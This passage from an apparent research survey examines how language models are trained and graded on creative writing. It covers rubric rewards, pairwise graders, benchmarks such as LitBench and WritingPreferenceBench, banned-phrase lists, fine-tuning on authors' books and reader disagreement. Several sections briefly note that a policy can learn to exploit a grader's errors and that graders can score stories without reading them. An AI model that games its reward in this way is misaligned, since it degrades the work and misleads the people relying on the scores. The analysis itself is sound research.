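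The advantage of comparing nearly disappeared on medical questions, where scores with gradually added criteria improved the model by 13.4% and the full method improved it by 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues explain that a grader can easily check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, so its scores are already reliable. It has much more trouble scoring how good a plot is, so comparing texts helps more there.

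### One verdict or thirteen

RcRL compares whole stories, but its reward is still a weighted sum, because it adds up the win rates on the separate criteria. Motwani and colleagues defend this with a mathematical argument. Suppose that a trainer wants to improve originality. A verdict on originality alone depends on the difference Δ between two drafts in that quality. An overall verdict depends on

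α·Δ + Z

where α is the weight of originality in the grader's judgement and Z is the combined effect of all the other differences. If Z is large, the grader may prefer the less original draft, and the policy has no way of knowing why. When the drafts are closely matched, an overall verdict carries about α² times as much information about originality as a separate verdict does. With 13 equally weighted criteria, that is 1/169.

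The argument assumes that a judgement of a whole story is a weighted sum of judgements on criteria. People who defend holistic judgement dispute this. If an editor prefers draft B because its plain sentences suit its evasive narrator, that reason can't be split into a difference in style plus a difference in character. A trainer who wants better stories, rather than more of one quality, may also care little about which criterion decided a verdict. The results don't settle the question, since none of the published variants uses a grader with no criteria.

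Both kinds of comparison need a grader that can recognise the better draft. Motwani and colleagues work out how much depends on this. Take two drafts of the same story and keep the one the grader prefers. The expected gain in quality over a single draft is

Gap = μ × ν

where μ is the average difference in quality between two drafts, and ν is how much more often than half the time the grader picks the better one, with larger differences counting for more. Suppose every pair differs by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A grader that is right 54% of the time gives a gain of 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008. A grader that is right 82% of the time gives 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064, eight times as much. For small updates under idealised conditions, the improvement from training is proportional to this gap. If ν is negative, because the policy has learned to exploit the grader's errors, training makes the stories worse.

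### How well graders predict readers' votes

Fein and colleagues compared graders' choices with reader votes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. Their test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, and a separate training set has 43,827.

Popularity depends on more than quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Every story had at least 10 votes, and the vote counts in a pair had to differ by at least 25%. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so they kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. The more popular story was the longer one in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length didn't predict popularity. A small reward model trained on data without the length filter learned to prefer the longer story in most cases.

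| Grader | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no special training | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, no special training | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no special training | 73% |
| Model trained to explain its choice first | 72% |
| Best model trained to choose without explaining | 78% |
| Best scalar reward model | 78% |

On this test, graders do much better than chance, and a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters outperforms far larger general models. The trained graders do worse when they write out their reasons before judging.

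It is less clear what the votes measure. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that social motives affect voting and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. They read 50 pairs and found that the winning stories often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. A reward model trained on these votes would probably favour such stories over quiet ones with open endings.

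The test also used stories written by people, whereas a grader in reinforcement learning has to judge a model's writing. To check whether the results carry over, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. They used their best scalar reward model to select the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring story in each set, and 46 crowd workers compared the two. The workers chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The reward model's 16-point gap is small for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories, and two drafts from the middle of the ranking would presumably be even harder to tell apart.

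### Pairs matched for correctness

A grader might pass such tests by noticing mistakes rather than recognising good writing. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Beyond Correctness*. Their WritingPreferenceBench contains 1,800 pairs of model-written texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, across eight genres including fiction, poetry and advertising copy. They discarded texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, as well as pairs with large differences in length.

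On average, scalar reward models picked the text that people preferred 52.7% of the time, and general language models with no special training did so 53.9% of the time, both close to chance. The best generative reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality may require a model to reason explicitly before it decides.

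Their full results support that conclusion less well than the headline figures do. Most of the apparent advantage comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The other two generative reward models scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English, no better than the best scalar model, which scored 62.6%. The general language models also showed no benefit from reasoning. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't, scored 68.7%. These results, along with the LitBench finding that written explanations reduced accuracy, make it more likely that RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B succeeded for some other reason, such as its training data.

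The results also seem to contain an error. In English, the scalar models AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical accuracies in seven of the eight genres, and the same average. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to match so closely, so one row probably repeats the other by mistake. Leaving out the Skywork row raises the scalar average only to 53.5%, so the error would not change the overall result. It does weaken the claim that larger scalar models are no better, which relies heavily on that row.

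Ying and colleagues also emphasise that accuracy varies widely between genres, with one scalar model scoring 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another scoring 81.8%. Those figures equal 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11, and nearly all the other results for Chinese poetry are also multiples of one eleventh. If the category has only 11 pairs, such swings are not surprising.

The human preferences in this benchmark came from scores given to individual texts, not from direct comparisons. Eleven annotators took an eight-hour course and practised on 50 examples. They then used general and genre-specific guidelines to score each text from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative and publishable, and a 2 meant competent but predictable. A pair entered the benchmark if the scores differed by at least one point and at least two of three annotators scored the same text higher. The benchmark therefore tests whether graders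 can reproduce the ranking that people reach after training on a shared rubric. Readers without that training might rank the same texts differently.

### When a rubric helps the grader

By mid-2026, newer graders had done only slightly better on these pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, which tests graders on several kinds of long text. Its creative-writing part consists of 526 items from WritingPreferenceBench, so it updates the earlier result but does not test it independently. The graders compared each pair in both orders, because language models often favour one position over the other.

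Chen, Dong and colleagues ran each grader with and without a rubric. The effect on creative writing was very different from the effect on research reports:

| Grader | Creative writing, no rubric | Creative writing, rubric | Research reports, no rubric | Research reports, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% | 38.3% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 47.3% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 59.3% | 72.0% |
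| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% | 55.0% | 71.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 59.7% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 63.9% | 63.7% | 58.3% | 69.7% |

A rubric improved each of these graders by at least 11 points on research reports. On creative writing, it helped only GPT-5.2, and the others stayed the same or did slightly worse. Part of this difference may come from the format, since the graders scored the reports one at a time, and a rubric helps define what each score means. Still, if written criteria captured what the annotators valued in the creative texts, they should have helped more than one of these graders.

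GPT-5.2's result also affects how far RcRL's evidence can be trusted, because GPT-5.2 was the grader that tracked RcRL's progress past 1,000 steps. Without a rubric, it did little better than chance on these pairs. It may be more reliable when the difference in quality is larger, as it probably was between the trained and untrained models. Its overall preference for the trained model on FictionBench, 73.9%, was close to the annotators' 70.5%. But the difference between step 1,000 and step 1,300 is much smaller, which makes an unreliable grader more likely to get the comparison wrong.

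### Learning from editors' changes

An editor's revision shows which version of a text is better and where it is better, while votes and scores show only which text is better. The versions before and after editing have nearly the same plot, characters and length, so most of the differences between them are changes the editor thought worth making. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained reward models on professional writers' edits of model-written paragraphs.

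A reward model trained on edits doesn't require anyone to state a criterion. An editor can cut a stale simile without explaining what makes it stale, and the model learns from many such cuts. But it also learns the editors' habits, which remain implicit, as in other learned reward models. Edits to single paragraphs also contain little information about qualities of a whole story, such as whether the ending follows from the opening or whether the narrator was the right choice.

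## Style and voice

Style consists of recurring, describable choices of language, such as sentence length, formality, and how often metaphors appear. Voice is a reader's sense that one particular person is speaking, and that these choices belong together because they are that person's. An editor can cut every stale simile from a story and still leave it sounding as if nobody in particular wrote it.

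### Two plain passages

Suppose a rubric requires short sentences, everyday words, physical detail and restrained emotion. This invented passage has all four:

> My mother died in March. I washed her four cups and dried them. One had a chip in the rim. The water was hot and the kitchen smelled of soap. Then I went out and fed the hens. It was cold. The hens came running, as they always did.

So does this one:

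> My mother died in March. She had four cups and she counted them, so I counted them. One had a chip. She blamed me for that chip for thirty years, and it was my brother. I fed the hens late. She'd have said something.

Sentences in both passages average about seven words. The first could come from almost anyone who has lost a mother, while the narrator of the second is still arguing with her. A rough test of voice is whether a few lines are enough to predict how the speaker would treat something new. From the second passage, a reader could probably guess how the narrator would describe the funeral. Readers will apply this test differently, and some may hear a voice in the first passage too.

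One objection is that voice is just many style features taken together. In *What is Good?*, a study of how language models judge literary prose, Moëll (2026) points out that programs can identify authors from measurable features of their texts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) quotes Sobel on copyright. Sobel calls style "a holistic attribute" made up of many expressive choices, which the law might protect in combination even if it protects none of them individually.

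Voice may well consist of describable choices, but a trainer who wants to reward it has to know which choices go together. The second narrator counts things, remembers old accusations and expects criticism from the dead, and a list of those traits would be useless for any other narrator.

### How much a criterion leaves to the grader

A program can check some style criteria, such as average sentence length or whether a banned phrase appears. Others require a grader to read the text, but readers who understand the terms will mostly agree on whether the register is informal or whether the text contains concrete detail.

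Evaluative criteria use words such as "authentic" or "natural rhythm", which name a quality without explaining how to recognize it. Such a criterion doesn't help a grader that can't already tell authentic prose from an imitation, and is hardly needed by one that can. The criterion "scientifically accurate", from the earlier discussion of vague rubrics, also doesn't explain how to judge the writing, but a grader could look up the science, which it can't do for natural rhythm.

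### A plain style and an ornate sample

The Plain Narrative rubric, which Huang and colleagues used to control their model's style, mixes all three kinds. Its three criteria contain eight indicators. They illustrate the result with "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back", a story the stylised version of Rubicon wrote in answer to the question "When in your life have you felt the most alive?"

| Indicator | Kind | In the mountain story |
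|---|---|---|
| Voice: calm acceptance of fate, life and death | Recognisable | "a primal thrill" |
| Voice: physical detail, not abstract concepts | Recognisable | Gravel and gloves, but also "self and universe" |
| Voice: restrained emotion | Recognisable | "wild, untamed spirit" |
| Ideas: insight that emerges naturally, without lecturing | Partly evaluative | The last two paragraphs each end by stating a lesson |
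| Ideas: valuing ordinary life without romanticising it | Recognisable | A solo trek in the Swiss Alps |
| Language: short, plain sentences and natural speech | Partly countable | The first three sentences have 17, 25 and 34 words |
| Language: specific, evocative sensory detail | Partly evaluative | Numb fingers and burning lungs, but also "a symphony of ache" |
| Language: natural rhythm, without too much polish | Evaluative | Depends on the reader's ear |

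Huang and colleagues describe the resulting style as "generally plain and informative", but this story is neither plain nor informative. The original model replied with a disclaimer that it has no emotions and a list of possible moments. The trained model wrote a scene with a narrator, though the narrator speaks in the elevated style that the rubric was meant to prevent.

The rubric's wording can't be the whole explanation, because several indicators are clear enough to rule this story out. A program that counted words per sentence would have caught one of the failures. The grader may have rewarded ornament as "evocative" detail, or the training may not have changed the model enough. Huang and colleagues give no scores for the story, so we can't tell which.

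A second stylised sample, in Chinese, comes closer to meeting the rubric. The narrator's father, a foreman in a textile mill, hands over socks with crooked stitches, knitted from the wool of an old jumper. The crooked stitches are the kind of concrete detail the rubric asks for, but the narrator adds that the socks weighed more than any gift. The story also compares the father's breathing to an old ox's and his spine to a bow, and it ends with a metaphor in which the mornings he carried his child to school become calluses on the narrator's palms.

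Each criterion gets one score, and the rubric doesn't describe what separates a 3 from a 4. Short sentences can therefore make up for stilted rhythm within that score, before the trainer applies any weights.

Several indicators describe the speaker's outlook more than the language. They bring the rubric closer to voice because they describe a person, but that person is the same in every story. The narrator with the chipped cup, who has held a grudge for thirty years, could lose marks for lacking calm acceptance, while the narrator who just feeds the hens would not.

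### Praise for vocabulary, and scores that barely depend on it

Moëll found that a grader's written reasons can be a poor guide to what determines its scores, so reading the Plain Narrative grader's reasons may not show a developer whether the rubric works as intended.

The grader was DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It first sorted 30 texts, from novels by Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf to anonymous forum posts, into six tiers and placed 80% of them correctly. Its reasoning often included praise for the precise vocabulary of the best texts. Moëll then rewrote five famous passages by hand, each in six ways. The passages were by Morrison, Woolf, Gabriel García Márquez, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. DeepSeek R1 scored the originals and the rewrites.

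Simpler vocabulary caused no loss in the first run, but Moëll repeated the experiment five times and found a small average loss. A second model, QwQ, had a single exploratory run, in which one of the voice evaluations failed.

| Change to the passage | Average loss, DeepSeek R1 | Average loss, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Less imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
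| Neutral voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

For DeepSeek R1, simplifying the sentence structure lowered scores on a ten-point scale by nearly seven times as much as simplifying the vocabulary. Removing sensory detail and metaphor also lowered scores only slightly, which matters for rubrics that reward vivid detail. However, these were overall scores, and a separate score for imagery might have fallen more.

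The effect of a neutral voice varied greatly between authors, lowering Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by only 0.4. Orwell's voice may contribute less to his score, or a neutral rewriting may remove less from his prose because it is already plain.

Some alterations were also larger than others. In the opening of Morrison's *Beloved*, the version with simpler vocabulary replaces "spiteful" with "mean" and "venom" with "anger". The neutral version begins "The house at 124 was haunted", which changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure and how much the reader knows, so voice alone can't explain its larger loss.

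Moëll also cautions that the grader may have scored Morrison's reputation along with her sentences, since it named the author or the work for four of the five texts in the top tier. To test this, Moëll wrote unfamiliar passages in the manner of five famous authors. These averaged 7.8 over repeated runs, against 9.3 for the originals, but Moëll acknowledges that the imitations were also worse writing. Moëll also notes that the study used only one prompt and five altered passages.

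It also had no human readers for comparison. If readers also barely minded the simpler words, the grader's scores would be sound and only its explanations would be misleading. That error would do less harm in training, because only the scores change the policy.

### Lists of forbidden habits

Some features of model prose are easy to count. Huang and colleagues had the original model and the main version of Rubicon begin a story about a lighthouse keeper who finds a message in a bottle. Both named the keeper Elias and put a serpent on the bottle's seal. Developers can list such habits and penalise them.

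Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built the lists automatically. They had each model write 2,000 responses to creative-writing prompts and divided the frequency of each word or phrase by its frequency in human writing. Gemma-3-12b used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do, and the words "voice trembling slightly" 731 times as often. The lists were similar within a family of models but differed between families, so one developer's list may not suit another's model.

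Their first remedy works while the model is writing. When a banned phrase appears, the program returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and chooses again:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

The strength s runs from 0, which allows the phrase, to 1, which in effect forbids it. Suppose a user requests an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" is on the list and s is 0.2. The word's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099, but the next candidate, "mural", has a probability of only 0.0005, so the program keeps "tapestry". In most other contexts, the program would choose a better alternative.

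The backtracking slows writing by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list, so Paech and colleagues also trained models to avoid the phrases. Where "Elara" would begin, for example, training makes several other names more probable and leaves the probabilities of the rest of the vocabulary almost unchanged. A rubric penalty is much less precise, because GRPO would lower the probability of every token in the draft along with the name.

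With a list of 4,000 patterns, this training removed 90% of the banned phrases from gemma-3-12b's writing. The quality score fell from 67.8 to 67.3 out of 100. Direct Preference Optimization, a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, removed 81% and lowered the score to 58.2. The quality scores came from language models, and Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the test.

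The score stayed nearly constant, so a developer can remove stock phrases without much damage, and removing them didn't improve the writing by the grader's measure. Human readers might well see an improvement, since the name "Elara" may bother them more than it affects the grader's score. But renaming the princess Freya and changing nothing else doesn't make the narrator more distinctive.

Writing can pass a rubric's checks for bad habits and still show them, as in one test from NC Bench (2026), a benchmark that includes such checks. GPT-5 wrote a scene in which two old friends meet by chance in a Soho bar. The scene scored 86% on 30 checks, with full marks on 22, including those for clichés, purple prose and telling the reader about emotions. Yet in the first sentence the bar's walls hold the damp "like a secret", and a line near the end names an emotion directly, with "bits of regret" glittering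 in a cracked lens.

The two friends also sound alike. One says her job title is "a hyphen away from sleep", and the other calls her former partner "a postcode I don't live in". Each line might suit a witty character, but both women talk like this for most of the scene. No check on the list tests whether a reader could tell them apart with the names removed.

Some of the checks are doubtful. The scene scored zero for starting too many sentences with the subject, which is normal in plain English prose. The program also flagged a sentence about a red umbrella dripping on black tile as technical jargon. One run can't show how often such errors occur, but a policy trained on these checks would learn to avoid whatever they flag, even when the flag is wrong.

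### Learning a voice from books

Examples can convey a voice without a list of its features. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models given a description and a few samples with models trained on an author's complete works.

In one study, 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Each writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and voice, and a description of the passage's intended content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt.

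Five doctoral students in English literature helped write the descriptions. In the one for Ottessa Moshfegh, which Chakrabarty and Dhillon reproduce, her characters are "amoral, frank, bleakly funny, very smart". Someone who knows her novels will recognise them in this, but it would teach a writer who doesn't know them little about how to write sentences like hers.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (continued its training on new examples) for each of 30 living authors. They bought the author's books, divided them into short excerpts and had GPT-4o describe the content of each. The model learned to turn each description back into the author's own words. The researchers left the original of the test passage out of the training data. This is imitation training, with no rubric or reward.

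The same 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared the AI and human passages without knowing which was which. To judge style, they also saw the author's original and chose the closer imitation.

| Readers | Question | Chose AI, prompt only | Chose AI, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
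| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasise odds ratios, which make the change look larger. Among the trained writers, the ratio rose from 0.16 to 8.16 for style and from 0.13 to 1.87 for quality. These ratios divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so each is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. A reader who chooses the AI passage 74% of the time has odds of about 2.8 to 1, and 2.8 squared is about 8. The table's percentages for prompted models come from reversing this calculation.

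Even so, the reversal among trained writers is large. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more strongly it flagged a prompted passage, the less likely trained writers were to choose it. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of this effect, and three measured features of style together accounted for 25.4%. Most of the effect came from something the researchers hadn't measured, which suggests that a list of forbidden habits would miss much of what put these readers off.

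Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that some features of literary prose can't be specified in a prompt because they come from decisions made sentence by sentence. The experiment is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it. The prompts already included a description and 20 examples, and fine-tuning used on average 583 times as much text as the prompt, so the experiment mainly compares a small amount of evidence about a voice with a much larger amount. It didn't include a model trained with a rubric reward.

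Other differences may have favoured fine-tuning. The prompted results average three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned results come from one model and 30 authors. GPT-4o corrected grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned passages before anyone judged them. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may imitate authors better from a prompt alone. The human writers were also imitating someone else's voice, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer the AI passages to Moshfegh's own writing.

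Matching a voice is also different from writing well. After the AI was fine-tuned, trained writers chose its passages 74% of the time for style but only 58% for quality. Fine-tuning can copy a voice from existing books, but it doesn't help a developer decide what a new narrator should sound like.

The trained writers recognised voice with moderate consistency when they had an original to compare against. Their agreement on style (kappa) was 0.58 for the prompted passages and 0.54 for the fine-tuned ones. A developer could use the same setup for reinforcement learning by giving the grader a reference passage and two drafts, and rewarding the draft that sounds more like the reference's author. The grader would not need a written definition of the voice, but it would need a suitable passage for every voice the developer wanted to reward.

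## Emotional resonance and disagreement among readers

A grader can check a draft's voice by comparing it with a reference passage. Emotional resonance is harder to check because it occurs in the reader. The same text can move one reader to tears and bore another, even when both have understood it correctly.

Rubrics still include emotional resonance. It is the sixth of thirteen criteria in RcRL, a method that adds criteria one at a time, and the grader has to judge from the text alone how a person would respond to it.

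### Emotion in the text and emotion in the reader

A story can name an emotion ("she was heartbroken") or show it, such as through a tear running down a character's cheek. A grader can find and quote either one, but that does not establish whether the sentence moves readers. A description of a widower setting two places at the table names no feeling, yet it may affect a reader more than a remark about grief filling the house. The easiest way to check a criterion such as "conveys strong emotion" is to look for statements that name the emotion.

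Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues (2024) warn in *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* that adding emotional content, or making it more intense, may weaken a reader's response. They connect this with the "compassion fatigue" of people who read news about mass tragedies. A reward for visible emotion would not discourage a model from adding too much.

### The Psychological Depth Scale

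Harel-Canada and colleagues tried to measure the effect by asking readers about it. They reviewed 95 articles and books, collected 143 possible criteria and merged them into five dimensions, which they call the Psychological Depth Scale:

- emotion provocation: how strongly the story makes the reader feel something, pleasant or not;
- empathy: whether the reader identifies with the characters and shares their experience;
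- engagement: whether the story holds the reader's attention;
- authenticity: whether it expresses genuine human experience;
- narrative complexity: whether the plot and characters are rich and intricate.

The last two describe the text at least as much as the reader. But for all five, the researchers assume that readers will know when a story has succeeded, even if nobody can easily explain how.

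Five undergraduates in English and psychology at the University of California, Los Angeles, rated 97 short stories from 1 to 5 on each dimension. Some stories came from r/WritingPrompts, and five language models of 2023 wrote the others. The students' agreement averaged 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

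As with kappa, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. The students' score of 0.72 means they disagreed 28% as much as chance would predict. Scores on the five dimensions ranged only from 0.70 to 0.74, so the students agreed about as much on emotional effect as on complexity.

As in the Torrance study, wide differences in quality probably helped the raters agree. Average empathy ratings ranged from 2.07 for Reddit stories with few votes to 3.68 for GPT-4's stories. The most popular Reddit stories averaged 2.95 for empathy, well below GPT-4's, but the two groups' ratings for emotion provocation did not differ significantly.

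The researchers also tested language models as graders. GPT-4o's scores had an average correlation of 0.42 with the students' ratings. This rose to 0.51 when GPT-4o rated each story five times, each time as a different kind of reader, and the researchers averaged the results. However, the ratings from the five roles agreed with one another at 0.92, far more than the students' ratings did, so the role-play reproduced little of the disagreement among real readers.

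### Sixty closely matched pairs

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a harder test, in which readers applied the same five dimensions to stories of similar quality. The researchers took 15 premises from r/WritingPrompts and five from the writing site Reedsy. For each premise, they generated three pairs of stories, each story 400 to 600 words long. Every pair included one story by a reasoning model, either GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1. Two pairs compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, once with GPT-5's reasoning effort set to automatic and once with it set to high. The third compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

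Seven undergraduates, again from English and psychology departments, read all 60 pairs without knowing which model had written which story. For each pair, they chose the better story on each dimension and then the one they preferred overall, with no ties allowed.

The researchers also built a grader from several versions of Llama and Qwen models. They gave each version some rated examples from the 2024 stories, and for each dimension they kept the version that best matched the original students' ratings. The combined grader's correlation with those ratings was 0.646, compared with 0.51 for GPT-4o. The 0.646 is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same stories to choose the versions and to measure the correlation. The grader then scored each new story separately, and the researchers counted the story with the higher average score in each pair as its choice.

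| Pair | Readers' overall votes for the reasoning model | Grader's choices of the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 (high) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 20 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 19 of 20 |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 59 of 60 |

Readers modestly preferred GPT-5 and leaned slightly against R1, though the R1 result is consistent with no preference. The grader chose the reasoning model almost every time. This contrast comes partly from the format, because a small but steady difference in scores is enough to win every pair. The average difference was only 0.41 points on the five-point scale, but training on comparisons would turn it into a strong, consistent push toward the reasoning model, even for the DeepSeek stories, where most readers' votes went the other way.

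The readers hardly agreed with one another. Alpha averaged 0.070 over the six questions, and two readers gave the same answer 53.8% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Alpha was highest for empathy, at 0.185, and lowest for narrative complexity, at 0.018.

The fall from 0.72 to 0.070 can't be attributed only to these stories being closer, because the task also changed from rating single stories to choosing between two. But the 0.070 figure is more relevant to reinforcement learning, where the drafts are also closely matched.

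Readers chose R1's story as more emotionally provoking 61.4% of the time, but as more engaging only 39.3% of the time. A reward for provoking emotion would have favoured R1, whose stories won only 42.9% of the overall votes.

In one pair of stories, which the researchers present as an extreme case, the premise called for hiding something from the reader until the end. GPT-5 wrote a monologue addressed to a woman clearing out her childhood home, and the last sentence reveals that the speaker is the house. GPT-4o wrote about a girl whose brother has died. She has a photograph in her pocket, and she whispers "Happy birthday, Jamie" as a tear runs down her cheek. All seven readers chose GPT-4o's story for empathy and six chose it for emotion provocation, while five preferred GPT-5's for engagement and complexity. Five of the seven preferred GPT-4o's story overall.

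The grader preferred the house story on every dimension, scoring it 5.00 against 4.90 for empathy. One reader called the girl's story "simple, a bit on the nose", and many writing teachers would agree. The girl's story displays grief openly, yet these readers still found it easier to empathise with than the house story. A rubric that penalised displayed emotion would therefore have been as wrong about these readers' responses as one that simply rewarded it.

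### Short sentences

The grader tended to give lower engagement scores to stories with longer average sentences (correlation of −0.70). It also tended to give somewhat lower scores on every dimension to stories with a more varied vocabulary (correlations between −0.14 and −0.37).

These correlations don't show that the grader was merely counting words. Readers also tended to prefer the reasoning model's story when its sentences were shorter than the other story's, with a correlation of −0.59 across the 60 pairs. Sentence length can't explain why the grader chose DeepSeek's R1 over V3 in 19 of 20 pairs, because the two models wrote sentences of nearly equal length. The grader didn't simply favour familiar prose either, because the reasoning models' stories were harder for one of its Llama models to predict.

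### Noise or taste

Low agreement can mean that the readers were partly guessing or that they had definite but different tastes. Someone training a model would need a different remedy for each.

Some votes may have been guesses, since readers had to choose a story even when they had no preference, and three of the seven reported fatigue. On one pair, a reader wrote that story A was predictable and story B more authentic, but the recorded overall vote is for A. That may be a mistake, or the reader may have liked the predictable story better. All seven readers agreed on only one of the 60 pairs, and their comments praise the story they chose for its emotional and philosophical depth. But seven random votes would all match about once in 64 pairs, so this agreement is weak evidence of a shared standard.

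If the disagreement is noise around a shared standard, averaging over more readers will reduce it. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how the reliability of an average grows with the number of raters. With agreement of 0.070, a trainer would need about 53 readers per pair to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target in psychological testing. RcRL compares 28 pairs on each prompt, so the trainer would need nearly 1,500 human verdicts per prompt on a single question.

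The results also suggest that readers' tastes really differ. One reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 80.0% of pairs and another in only 36.7%. If all seven readers had shared the pooled preference of 55.2%, chance would have left nearly all of them within about 13 points of it. The researchers also found that some readers' overall choices depended mainly on engagement and authenticity, while others gave weight to all five dimensions. This finding is weaker because readers answered all six questions about a pair together, so someone who picked a favourite and then gave it most of the other votes would also look consistent. Having readers judge the same pair twice would have been a more direct test, but none did.

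In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) found signs in a larger sample that readers' tastes follow patterns. They combined five datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, coherence and changes in sentiment. They describe each reader's taste as a weighted sum of those features, like a rubric's total but with different weights for each reader.

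The readers fell into two groups. Most non-experts cared about readability and rich language, while most experts gave more weight to rhetorical variety and to how themes and emotion develop through the story. Marco and colleagues argue that this explains why some studies find that readers prefer AI stories and others find that they prefer human ones.

The experts and the other readers mostly judged different collections of stories, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the stories. The weights are also approximate, since a model that allowed features to interact predicted readers' choices better than a simple sum did.

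If tastes differ in this way, more readers will make the average more precise without making it more useful. Suppose that half the readers like restraint and half like open feeling, and that they score three drafts as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Draft | Readers who like restraint | Readers who like open feeling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, restrained | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B, in between | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
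| C, openly emotional | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Draft B earns the highest reward, so training makes it more probable and A and C less probable, although every reader had a different favourite. The average also depends on who is in the sample. If two-thirds of the readers were in the first group, A would earn the highest reward.

Disagreement among readers also limits how well any single verdict can match their preferences. Going by the agreement figures for overall preference, a grader that picked the majority's choice on all 60 pairs would match only about two-thirds of the individual votes. This limit doesn't show up in benchmarks that leave out contested cases, as *Beyond Correctness* does.

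### Graders that agree with themselves

Language models can make thousands of judgments cheaply, and they agree with one another far more than people do. In the study of 60 pairs, all five versions of the grader favoured the reasoning models, in 77.5% to 96.3% of single-dimension comparisons. Three of the five used the same Llama model. Readers chose differently, which could not be predicted from the graders' agreement.

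*SAGE* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) relies heavily on this kind of agreement. Its system scores stories on twelve cultural, emotional and philosophical dimensions. The emotional ones include contradictory feelings, access to characters' inner lives, and whether the plot justifies the emotion. These all concern how a text represents feeling, so a story could score well on each without moving its readers.

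Wang and Zhou applied the system to 50 canonical stories, 30 pulp magazine stories and 20 stories written by language models. GPT-5-mini scored each story and reviewed its scores over several rounds before settling on a final set. A second evaluator, also running on GPT-5-mini, then scored the story. Wang and Zhou report that 98.8% of scores converged and that the two evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. They conclude that such a system can be as reliable as expert literary criticism.

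Both figures rely on lenient thresholds. A score counts as converged if it changes by less than 0.3 points between the fourth and fifth rounds, and the two evaluators count as agreeing if their scores are within 0.5 points on a five-point scale. It is also unclear how independent the second evaluator was. According to the main description, it worked without the first evaluator's results, but the appendix lists those results among its inputs.

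In another condition, the grader saw only a story's title and author. Its average emotional score was 3.93, almost the same as the 3.98 it gave when it saw only the text. Wang and Zhou suggest that textual analysis and critical reputation may lead to the same judgement, but 20 of the stories were by language models and had no critical reputation. The averages could also be similar even if the scores for individual stories differed greatly. The result does at least show that the grader can produce plausible average scores for emotional depth without reading the stories.

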